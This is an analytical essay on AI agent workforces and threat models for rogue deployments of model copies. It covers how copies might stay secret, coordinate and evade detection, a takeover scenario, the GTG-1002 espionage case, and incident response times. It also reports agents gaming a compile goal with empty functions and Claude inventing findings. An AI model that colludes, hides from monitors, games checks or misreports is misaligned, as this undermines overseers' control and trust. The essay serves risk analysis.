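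The tasks were also tiny. The average budget was 4,800 tokens, which a model writing 100 tokens a second would use up in 48 seconds. On a job that short, a few messages can easily use more tokens than the work itself. A project that would take one agent months leaves far more room for the benefits of coordination to exceed the overhead.

### A compiler and a translation

Two projects in 2026 used more agents than Kim and colleagues did, for days at a time, and the agents worked with little direct communication. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes one from February, in which Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a program that turns C code into instructions for a processor. The agents had no manager and could not message each other. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the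 same task, the version-control software forced the second to pick another.

Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler at a cost of just under $20,000. It could build a working version of the Linux operating system.

For much of the project the work divided easily, because each agent could pick a different failing test. But when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, all 16 got stuck on the same bug, each fixing it and overwriting the others' fixes. Sixteen agents were no better than one until Carlini had GCC, an established compiler, handle most of the kernel's files and gave the new compiler only a random selection. If the kernel then failed, the bug had to involve the selected files, so different agents could work on different bugs.

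Carlini put most of his own effort into tests and other feedback that let the agents see whether they were making progress. The agents could not tell how much time had passed and would have spent hours running tests, so he added a fast option that ran only 1% or 10% of them. He made both changes himself after noticing why the agents had stalled.

The compiler also reached a limit that more sessions did not remove. New features often broke existing ones, and the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all its optimisations turned off. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and called it "a competent textbook implementation", in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

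The larger project was a translation of Bun, a program that developers use to run JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, who works at Anthropic, had Claude translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust in May 2026. According to his account for Bun, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, the project took 11 days, used about 64 instances at its peak and cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

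Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, which wrote them up as a guide for the other instances. After a trial on three files, he started the agents on all 1,448. Within about two minutes they were undoing one another's work with version-control commands. He banned those commands and later split the agents into four groups of 16, each with its own copy of the code. Two other instances reviewed each change without seeing the reasoning behind it.

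The agents translated all 535,496 lines in about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. They then had to fix about 16,000 compiler errors, get the program to start, and make it pass its tests on six combinations of operating system and processor. Two days of full testing reduced the number of failing test files from 972 to 23, and it took another day and a half before all the tests passed on Linux alone. Even instant translation would have shortened the project only from 11 days to nine if the later stages had taken the same time.

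In an extract that Willison (2026) published, Sumner says he spent most of the 11 days monitoring the process, reading outputs by hand and having Claude change its procedures when something went wrong. For example, some agents met the goal of getting the code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones, until he told the reviewers to reject such workarounds.

The agents in both projects wrote far more slowly than the roughly 100 tokens a second that models can produce. Carlini's 16 agents produced 140 million tokens in two weeks. If all of them ran throughout, each averaged about 7 tokens a second, slightly below the 8 a second that Epoch AI uses for human thought. Sumner's 64 instances produced 690 million in 11 days, or about 11 a second each. The agents must have spent most of their time on something other than writing, such as reading, waiting for tests or waiting for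 the machine. Sumner had left his rented computer at its default disk speed, and a single slow search could freeze it for minutes.

The Bun project also allows a rough conversion from instance-hours to person-hours. Sumner guesses that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, or 6,000 person-hours at 2,000 hours per engineer. Sixty-four instances running for 11 days come to about 17,000 instance-hours. Each instance-hour replaced roughly 20 minutes of an engineer's work, even though the project finished about 33 times faster in calendar time.

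The estimate depends on a guess by someone whose employer sells the model, and it leaves out Sumner's own hours and the repairs that followed. If fewer than 64 instances ran for much of the time, each did more than 20 minutes' worth of work. The job also suited parallel agents unusually well, because the old program defined exactly what the new one had to do and its tests contained over a million checks.

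Those tests missed some faults. Sumner lists 19 known ones that the translation introduced, all of which his team has since fixed. He merged the new code into the main version of Bun on 14 May, but as of 19 July the latest stable release was still the one from 12 May, two days before the merge (Willison, 2026).

### More code, fewer releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) report in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that a gap between finished code and released software is common. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared how the two developers' output changed.

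Developers who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents wrote about 17 times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of related changes) and worked on 1.5 times as many projects, but published only 1.3 times as many releases, the packaged versions that users install.

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline by human work at the later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one makes up very poorly for a shortage of the other. A simplified version of their model shows how strong the effect is. If code and human effort have equal weight, then

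output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. This is similar to Amdahl's law, with human effort as the part that copies don't speed up.

The results from app stores were weaker still. The number of new apps rose across four marketplaces, but total use of new apps did not. Either many of the additional apps were poor or users had not yet found them, and Demirer and colleagues could not tell which.

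The study is a limited guide to AI workforces. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and the matching reduces the resulting bias but may not remove it. The data exclude internal company software. Most importantly, the developers kept people in charge of review and release, while agents working without permission would have no reason to wait for people to do either.

### Research without a test to pass

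In both the compiler and the translation projects, the agents could use tests to find what to fix next. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents do without such tests. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits, and additional computing for experiments. The people who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

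The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed research directions much like the authors' own, then ruled them out based on small or artificial datasets. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and made no major changes of course after that.

Both agents spent less than half of their credits and stopped with hours to spare, so more time or money would probably not have rescued the papers. More copies might have helped if one of them had happened on a better approach. AI reviewers did give the agents useful criticism. Over dozens of rounds, they never accepted a paper, and they raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings.

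Two papers is a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

Agents have a much better record on research problems that can be scored automatically. Kirgis and colleagues list several projects in which AI systems matched or beat human experts on such problems, including one in which agents searched for faster ways to train a small language model. When the score is reliable, a developer can run thousands of attempts and discard the failures with little effort, instead of needing somebody to judge each one.

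### Do outside delays limit harm as well?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both worked on the study by Kirgis and colleagues, make a broader argument about delay in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy and society, a prediction that *Lab vs. Life* examines in detail. They argue that new methods first have to become useful applications, which people and institutions then have to adopt. The critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* notes in its outline of the essay that each stage has its own timescale.

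In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor apply the argument to risks as well as benefits. They argue that both arise when AI is deployed, so companies and governments have many chances to intervene between a new capability and its effects. They expect this to hold even if AI systems begin to improve themselves, because many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system.

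The evidence on software supports much of this. A seventeenfold increase in code led to a 30% increase in releases and no measurable increase in use. If a harm required the same kind of adoption, a developer with a million instances might still cause it only slowly. Some harms also require physical work that takes time however fast the planning goes. Making a biological weapon, for example, requires obtaining materials and working with them in a laboratory.

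The argument is weaker for harm that happens entirely in software. An agent that steals data or sabotages a program doesn't need customers, a reviewer's approval or a change in how an institution works. Agents inside an AI company are already deployed, with computers, credentials and work to do. Even ordinary releases can move quickly when one organisation controls every step. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, began using the new version of Bun on 17 June, about a month after Sumner merged it, and Sumner wrote that hardly anyone noticed.

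Some outside delays still slow such harms. A stolen password may be useless until its owner next logs in, a large file takes time to copy over a network, and a target's defences may block one route after another. More copies would help get past the defences, because they could try different routes at the same time.

An agent breaking into a computer can also usually tell at once whether it has got in. In that respect, the task is more like passing Bun's tests than writing a good research paper. The agent gets much less feedback on whether it has stayed hidden. It may never learn which of its failed attempts set off an alarm, and a thousand copies trying different routes would produce many more failed attempts for somebody to notice.

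## How do threat models change when the workers are copies?

A *threat model* is a statement of who or what might cause harm, how, and what would stop it. A bank's threat model might describe a gang of thieves with an accomplice on the staff. The bank might count on the gang having trouble finding a specialist who can open the vault, since few exist. Much ordinary security relies on limits like this, which are so familiar that people seldom write them down, and some of them don't apply to copies of an AI model.

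The copies might form a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. They might also work for spies or criminals.

### Five assumptions about human adversaries

| Assumption about a human group | What changes with copies | What still limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled people are scarce | Every instance has every skill the model has | No instance has a skill the model lacks |
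| Recruiting takes time and risks exposure | An operator starts instances in minutes and approaches no strangers | Somebody has to pay for the computers or take them over |
| Members tire, quarrel or defect | Instances don't tire, and may all be willing to go along | Instructions and histories can set instances against one another |
| Each member learns separately | Instances can share notes or whole task histories | Notes contain mistakes, and the weights stay fixed until someone retrains the model |
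| Removing the leader cripples the group | Any instance with a copy of the plan can take over | Whoever controls the computers can stop every instance on them |

The assumption that dangerous expertise is scarce fails most completely when workers can be copied. Police can watch the few people who know how to do something dangerous, and a group that loses one of them may need years to find another. Copying a capable model removes that shortage. But if the model can't do the work, a million instances may all get stuck at the same point, whereas a million people would probably include someone who could help.

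Recruiting is dangerous for a human group because any new member might be an informer. An operator who starts an instance doesn't face that risk in the same way. But a developer trying to stop a rogue deployment can run the same model, and the rogue agents might struggle to tell an instance the developer controls from one of their own.

Shared learning is a weaker advantage than it sounds, because information can degrade as agents pass it on. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, then answer questions about them. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Newer models would presumably do better, and an agent that copies a file exactly loses nothing. But a large group working from summaries of summaries could drift far from its plan.

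Copies in a leaderless group can also all share a weakness. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Gu and colleagues in which one malicious image could compromise a network of up to a million agents through their routine exchanges. The number of steps needed to spread through the network grew only logarithmically with its size.

### Would somebody talk?

People who doubt that a large secret plot exists often remark that somebody would have talked. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, turned the remark into a formula. Suppose that each of *N* members has a probability *p* of exposing the plot in any one year, on purpose or by accident, and that one leak is enough. If members leak independently, the chance of at least one leak in a year is

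φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Grimes uses φ as the average number of leaks per year, so the chance of exposure within *t* years is

*L* = 1 − e^(−φ*t*)

Grimes estimated *p*, the chance that any one member leaks the secret in a given year, from three exposed scandals. The lowest estimate came from PRISM, the US National Security Agency's surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Grimes assumed that all 30,000 of the agency's staff knew about it, that the secret lasted six years, and that the chance of exposure by then was one half. These assumptions give about four leaks a year per million members.

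At that rate, a plot can have only about 2,500 members if it is to keep its chance of exposure within five years below 5%. By Grimes's count, faking the Moon landings would have involved 411,000 people, and exposure would have been 95% likely within 3.7 years.

The formula multiplies together each member's chance of staying silent, which is correct only if the members' choices are independent. Copies start with the same dispositions, so if one instance would keep a secret, others in a similar position probably would too.

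Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a new model is the reporting kind, in which case each instance has a 1% chance of exposing an operation it takes part in. Otherwise the model is the silent kind, and each instance has a one-in-a-million chance. Averaged over both possibilities, an instance has a 0.1% chance of exposing the operation. The table compares a group of copies of this model with a group of independent members who each have a 0.1% chance.

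| Members | Chance of exposure, independent members | Chance of exposure, copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10.9% |

With 1,000 independent members, exposure is more likely than not. With 1,000 copies of one model, the probability is about 10%, nearly all of it from the chance that the model is the kind that reports. Adding another 9,000 copies raises the probability by less than one percentage point.

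A shared disposition protects the operation only if the copies are disposed to keep quiet. If the model sometimes reports plots, a thousand copies will almost certainly give the operation away. The developer can try to find out in advance by placing instances in staged plots and counting how many report them. In a thousand trials, a model that sometimes reports would produce about ten reports, and a model that keeps quiet would most likely produce none. Nobody can run such a test on human conspirators. The test would mislead, however, if the model could tell a staged plot from a real one.

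Accidental leaks are probably closer to independent, because they depend more on circumstances, which differ between instances. If each instance independently had a one-in-100,000 chance of exposing the group by mistake, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with 10,000 instances and almost 100% with a million.

For AI agents, the risk of exposure may also be better measured per action than per year. At Grimes's rate, 30,000 human conspirators would have only a 0.03% chance of exposure in a day. People's chances to leak accumulate over years of conversations and grudges, while an agent can make a revealing mistake with every action. A rogue group as busy as Anthropic's monitored agents would make about a billion decisions a month. If each decision had a one-in-a-billion chance of exposing the group, the chance of exposure that month would be 63%.

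### What critics say about the formula

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes estimated his leak rate from three exposed conspiracies. Nobody knows how many others have stayed secret, so the sample may make secrets look harder to keep than they are. Grimes acknowledges the possible bias but thinks his other assumptions favored conspirators enough to outweigh it.

The philosopher M Dentith, whose 2019 critique Hagen builds on, adds that the people who exposed the three scandals were not conspirators. Frederic Whitehurst, for example, revealed fraud at the FBI's crime laboratory but had taken no part in it. Hagen partly defends Grimes on this point, because all three whistleblowers worked in or for the institutions involved and so were more likely than most people to find out.

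Both critics also object that Grimes counted an institution's staff instead of the people who knew the secret. This can bias the results in either direction. If only 300 people had known about PRISM, the same calculation would give a per-person leak rate 100 times as high. But if only a few hundred people needed to know about a faked Moon landing, as Hagen suggests, counting all 411,000 greatly exaggerates the risk of exposure.

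Grimes's original equations for groups that shrink over time also implied that the total chance of having been exposed could fall as members died, which is impossible. In *Correction* (2016), Grimes replaced them with a version that adds up the risk over time, and maintained that his conclusions stood because they assumed groups of constant size. The corrected version suits AI workforces better, since their numbers can change within minutes. One critic in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) called the values Grimes put into the model "completely unsupportable". Grimes kept the assumption of independent leaks in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

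Even the corrected formula works badly for very large groups. Because φ can never exceed 1, the formula caps the average leak rate at one a year, so exposure takes at least about three years to become 95% likely. For a million members, *N* × *p* would be a more sensible leak rate.

The most important criticism for copies may be one that Hagen takes from the philosopher David Coady, that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy, so exposure doesn't mean they failed. A group of agents that could finish its work in a weekend would need to stay hidden only that long.

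### Could numbers replace superior intelligence?

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems no more capable than people could still overpower humanity by matching it in numbers and resources. His argument has roughly six steps:

1. A developer builds an AI that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do.
2. The hardware used to train it can then run several hundred million copies for about a year each.
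3. The copies earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to use it more efficiently, and their population grows to billions.
4. The AIs coordinate with each other to overthrow humanity.
5. They secure somewhere to operate that people cannot shut down.
6. With human-level skills and a population to rival humanity's, they build up enough resources and weapons to win.

Several hundred million copies would be more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. Karnofsky asks readers to picture a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He argues that if this would alarm them, AIs without bodies should too.

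The evidence falls well short of supporting the early steps yet. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers is far below several hundred million, and the third step requires finished work that people will pay for, not only more code. Neither gap looks permanent, and fewer copies could still do serious harm without defeating humanity.

Karnofsky assumes the fourth step instead of arguing for it. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AI systems that coordinate against humanity, and leaves the reasons to later posts. He says little about how the AIs would coordinate in practice, beyond noting that they could open email accounts and write to each other.

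Karnofsky's replies to objections depend heavily on that assumption. To the objection that many companies and governments would have AI, so no single system could prevail, he answers that this balance would not help if the AIs cooperated against people. Another objection is that people would notice warning signs. He expects some, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which rebels may wait for a good opportunity and then act together quickly. Both replies are much weaker if instances disagree, or if one company's AI would report another's.

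A second scenario in the post needs less agreement. If people ran only a few advanced AIs, a single one might take over enough computers to copy itself and keep growing. The copies would inherit its task history, and with it whatever purpose it was pursuing, so they would start out with much more in common than a million instances doing different jobs for a million customers.

### Would copies share an aim?

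In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) gives an evolutionary reason to expect copies to cooperate closely. He accepts that copies of an emulated brain would diverge over time, but argues that competition would favour *superorganisms*, groups whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the whole. In a January 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman applied the idea to intelligent software in general and compared such groups to social insects. Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala, who summarise the paper for the online forum LessWrong, attribute the superorganisms' advantage mostly to how easily a group could duplicate its members and preserve those with useful traits.

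A common way of breaking up human groups would work less well on copies that are willing to sacrifice themselves. Prosecutors offer one suspect a lighter sentence to testify against the rest, which works because the suspect cares about their own fate. An instance that doesn't mind being shut down, because others will carry on its work, has little reason to accept such an offer. Shulman also saw a possible benefit, since groups that cooperate so closely could help solve global coordination problems.

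His argument depends on groups that compete, multiply and pass on their traits. Today, developers and their customers mostly decide which models run and how many copies of each. If they noticed that a model put its copies ahead of its users, they would have good reason to drop it.

Copies with the same goal may still want different outcomes. Hammond and colleagues give the example of two agents that each want to win a prize only one can have. If a model learns to care about finishing its own task, its copies may compete for the same computers, but if it learns to care about some state of the world, such as whether a program works, they have a common interest.

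Even agents with a common interest can fail to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues trained one version of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of moving right for emergency vehicles and another on an Indian convention of moving left. When the two had to clear a path together, they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, while two copies without the special training failed in 2 of 40. A modest amount of extra training had made versions of one model incompatible. The experiment gave them no chance to agree on a side, however, and agents that can talk could have one announce its choice and the others follow.

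A record of past interactions can make instances less cooperative without any further training. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 87% of the time in one game when it saw no record of earlier rounds, but only 25% with the longest record. Gemma-3-12B almost always cooperated, regardless of the record's length. Whether a group of copies keeps cooperating over a long job may therefore depend on the model. Outside of games, OpenAI's agents both cooperated and clashed during an incident in July 2026.

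### How similarly do models behave?

Language models make many of the same mistakes, even when different companies built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong answer at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when their developers and designs differed.

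In a hiring simulation from the same study, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked applicants independently and at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm picked a language model at random to do the ranking, about 20% got none, because the firms' rankings were correlated. A company that has several models check an agent's work may likewise get far fewer independent checks than it has models.

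Kim, Garg and colleagues compared different models, and instances of a single model are presumably even more alike. Their paper cites a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, which found that one model's code was less varied than the code it had learned from, even when the randomness settings were changed. But instances that agree on an answer are not necessarily willing to help each other.

Researchers often use the *prisoner's dilemma* to study willingness to cooperate. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But if two copies are certain to choose alike, the only possible results are 2 points each or 1 point each, so cooperating looks better.

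The same reasoning works for imperfect copies. Suppose both players plan to cooperate and one considers defecting. If the other would make the same switch with probability *b*, defecting earns an average of

*b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × 3 = 3 − 2*b*

which is less than 2 whenever *b* is above one half. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate. *Evidential decision theory* counts a player's own choice as evidence of what a similar player will do. *Causal decision theory* recommends defecting, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's.

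*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested how nine models respond to this situation. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The researchers then told the models how similar the other player was, from 0 to 100%. Six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, completing the switch somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% and stopped at higher scores, though it did cooperate at high scores when the prompt named a test the score came from.

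Cooperation fell with more than two players, although under a version of the same theory a similarity above one half should still be enough. It is therefore risky to generalise from pairs to groups of thousands. The models were also responding to a similarity score, and Kundu and colleagues note that true copies would need the same weights, numerical precision, agent software and instructions, which they expect to be rare in practice.

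When the researchers told the models that the similarity score came from random coin tosses or die rolls, only two of the five models tested treated it as noise, and even those sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. A false claim of similarity might therefore persuade agents to work together. People trying to break up a rogue group might also be able to use such a claim to gain its trust.

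Other experiments found that cooperation varies widely between models. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), 25 models played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against one another and against fixed strategies. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5%. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Vallinder and Hughes in which all agents in a population ran on the same model and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Claude populations kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time, GPT-4 populations started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini populations often fell below 60%. A threat model that assumes all copies cooperate, or that none do, would be wrong for some models already in use.

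### When people direct the copies

A human operator can give every instance the same goal, so they don't need to arrive at one themselves. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The operators used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them.

Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Human operators stepped in at perhaps four to six important decision points in each campaign. At its peak, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human team could have matched by hand.

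If people had to do the remaining 10 to 20% of the work, and their time was the bottleneck, the same operators could handle five to ten times as much as before. This is a rough guide because a share of operations isn't the same as a share of human effort. The 10 to 20% figure also comes from Anthropic alone, which could see activity on its own service but had only a limited view of what the operators did elsewhere.

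Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, mistakes that a skilled human team would probably have made less often. It claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which used up some of the time they had saved. Anthropic described this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

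This group had more skilled labour available and less need to recruit than a conventional team. Secrecy also worked differently. According to Anthropic, the operators had misled the model about the purpose of the work, so the instances had little reason to report it. Dentith similarly points out that people can take part in a plot without realising that they are conspiring.

The operators depended on a single supplier of workers, Anthropic. It detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and banned accounts as it identified them during an investigation of about ten days. If the operators had run a model on their own computers, no outside company could have closed their accounts.

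## How long do people take to notice and stop a fast system?

Anthropic's ten-day investigation of GTG-1002 began only after somebody noticed the campaign. *Detection time* runs from the start of an activity until a responsible person understands that something is wrong. *Response time* runs from then until the activity stops. Together they make up the *exposure window*.

People usually need five steps to close the window:

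1. Recording: a computer or a person records a signal, such as an alert or an odd entry in a log.
2. Looking: someone looks at the signal.
3. Understanding: someone realises what it means.
4. Deciding: someone with the authority to stop the activity decides to do so.
5. Stopping: the stop takes effect.

A person pressing a button when a light comes on needs about a quarter of a second to get through all five steps. A driver who sees brake lights ahead might need a second or two. The driver is already watching the road, knows what brake lights mean, doesn't need permission and has a foot near the pedal. In an organisation, a different person may be responsible for each step, and the signal can wait in a queue at each handover. In IBM's latest survey of data breaches, companies took an average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach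 Report* (2026).

Long before anyone built AI agents, some automated systems caused damage in minutes, and good records exist of how people responded to three of those events.

### Slammer: over before anyone could act

A *worm* is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) describes how one worm spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. It started shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, and in the first minute the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes it had infected more than 90% of the machines that had the flaw. The researchers counted about 75,000 infected machines and thought the real number was higher. The worm carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic overloaded networks, put cash machines out of order and led airlines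 to cancel flights.

At that rate, a one-minute delay allows seven doublings, or about 130 times as many infected machines. Going from one machine to 75,000 takes a little over 16 doublings, or less than two and a half minutes if nothing slows the worm down. Code Red, a 2001 worm, doubled every 37 minutes, so it would have needed about ten hours to infect as many machines. That is long enough for someone to wake up, read about it and block it.

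Slammer spread faster than Code Red because Code Red had to contact a machine and wait for a reply before infecting it. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet and needed no reply, so an infected machine could send out copies as fast as its connection allowed.

Many sites began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, which Moore and colleagues call a quick response. Blocking was unusually easy because the worm's packets were simple to recognise and used a channel that few important services needed. But even the earliest blocking came long after the worm had infected almost every machine it could. Its own traffic had already slowed it by clogging the network, and the infections stopped because it had run out of machines to infect.

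Administrators had also had months to prevent the outbreak. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw in the summer of 2002, about six months before the worm appeared, and the worm infected only machines where nobody had installed it.

### The Flash Crash: a stop without an explanation

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and largely recovered within minutes. The disruption centred on the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports the official finding that a fund manager's automated program sold about 35,000 of these contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., as buyers were disappearing.

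At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange CME paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, says CME designed the safeguard for cascades of *stop-loss orders*, which sell automatically once a price falls to a set level and so push it down further. During the pause, traders can submit new buy orders, which the exchange matches with the waiting sell orders. Prices stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33, according to the official report, as quoted by the journalist Kevin Drum (2010).

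Understanding the fall took far longer than any other step. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), a page from the US futures regulator, lists preliminary findings on 18 May and final ones on 30 September. Regulators took nearly five months to publish a full explanation of a fall that a five-second pause had halted. The exchange could stop the fall without knowing the cause because it had decided in advance which price movements would trigger a pause.

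The pause solved only part of the problem. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, by which time prices were rising. The number of orders waiting in the E-Mini market stayed far below its earlier level, and FOW dates the start of a second shortage of buyers to about 2:45. The pause applied to only one contract on one exchange, so traders could still sell related shares and funds elsewhere.

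### Knight Capital: the warnings were already there

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. For about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, its order-routing system made trades that nobody wanted, and the company lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

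A few days earlier, a technician had installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth, which still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the setting that had once switched that function on. The function could also no longer detect when it had bought or sold enough, so it kept sending trades for each of the 212 customer orders that reached that server. Knight made about 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second.

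| Step | What happened at Knight |
|---|---|
| Recording | From about 8:01 a.m., a system sent staff e-mails naming the router and an error. By 9:30 there were 97. |
| Looking | Staff generally didn't read e-mails of this kind. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up. |
| Understanding | Staff couldn't quickly tell where the position came from, and searched for the fault while the router kept trading. |
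| Deciding | No procedure told the technicians when to disconnect a faulty system. |
| Stopping | The orders stopped about 45 minutes after the market opened. |

Knight had a warning almost an hour and a half before the first bad trade, but it still lost an average of about $10 million per minute of trading. The error was already recorded in 97 e-mails, so better recording wouldn't have helped much. The e-mails were not designed as alerts, and nobody was assigned to read them. OpenAI's staff also missed signals before they understood what their agents were doing in July 2026.

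The technicians also made things worse by acting before they understood the fault. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those as well. Disconnecting the router would have been safer than trying to repair it while it was running, and they could have done it without first finding the missing software.

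Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. Knight's total position, counting both purchases and sales, reached about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes. At that average rate, it would have passed $2 million in about a second, so a connected limit could have stopped the trading almost at once. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them.

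### Why an agent could be harder to stop

Slammer, the selling program and Knight's router were fast, but none could plan, adapt or change its aims. Slammer's writers made mistakes in the part of the program that picked new addresses at random, so many copies could never reach large parts of the internet. No copy could notice or correct the mistakes. The selling program went on selling after the market had turned, and Knight's router went on filling orders it had already filled many times over.

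They also made no attempt to hide. Slammer sent so much traffic that people noticed it within minutes. Moore and colleagues point out that a more sophisticated worm could have stopped spreading once it had infected every machine it could, then stayed dormant on them for later use. They thought people would then probably have needed hours or days just to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines.

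An agent could do this on its own initiative. It could try another channel if administrators blocked one, and slow down if it noticed it was attracting attention. Blocking Slammer's traffic worked because every copy behaved the same way, but a thousand agents could each write their own code for the same task.

Agents are much slower at each step, however. Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second, while Anthropic's agents averaged about one decision every 80 seconds. Agents that have to read, reason and wait for tools are unlikely to take over 75,000 machines in ten minutes, unless they write a worm to do it. People may therefore have more time to stop agents than they had to stop Slammer, but they may also need more time to work out what the agents are doing.

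### How long do intruders go unnoticed?

The record of computer break-ins is a better guide to how long an adaptable opponent can stay unnoticed, because human intruders can plan, hide and change course. Most of the regular statistics come from companies that sell security products and services, such as Google's Mandiant, CrowdStrike and IBM. All three benefit commercially when customers worry about fast or well-hidden attackers.

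Intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days in the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 days the year before, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). The median was 122 days for espionage and for cases in which North Korean IT workers got jobs under false pretences. These figures leave out intrusions that nobody has found yet, so the true times are probably longer.

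Intruders move much faster than that once they are inside. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal groups took an average of 29 minutes in 2025 to get from the first computer they entered to another one on the same network. The fastest took 27 seconds. The report describes the average as 65% faster than in 2024, which implies a 2024 average of about 48 minutes.

Many criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then give their access to a second group, which might, for example, encrypt the victim's files and demand a ransom. Mandiant found that the median time before this hand-off fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The drop mostly reflects a change in method rather than faster work. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) explains that the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so there is hardly anything left to hand over. Even so,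 defenders who used to have hours between a minor infection and the arrival of a more dangerous group may now have none.

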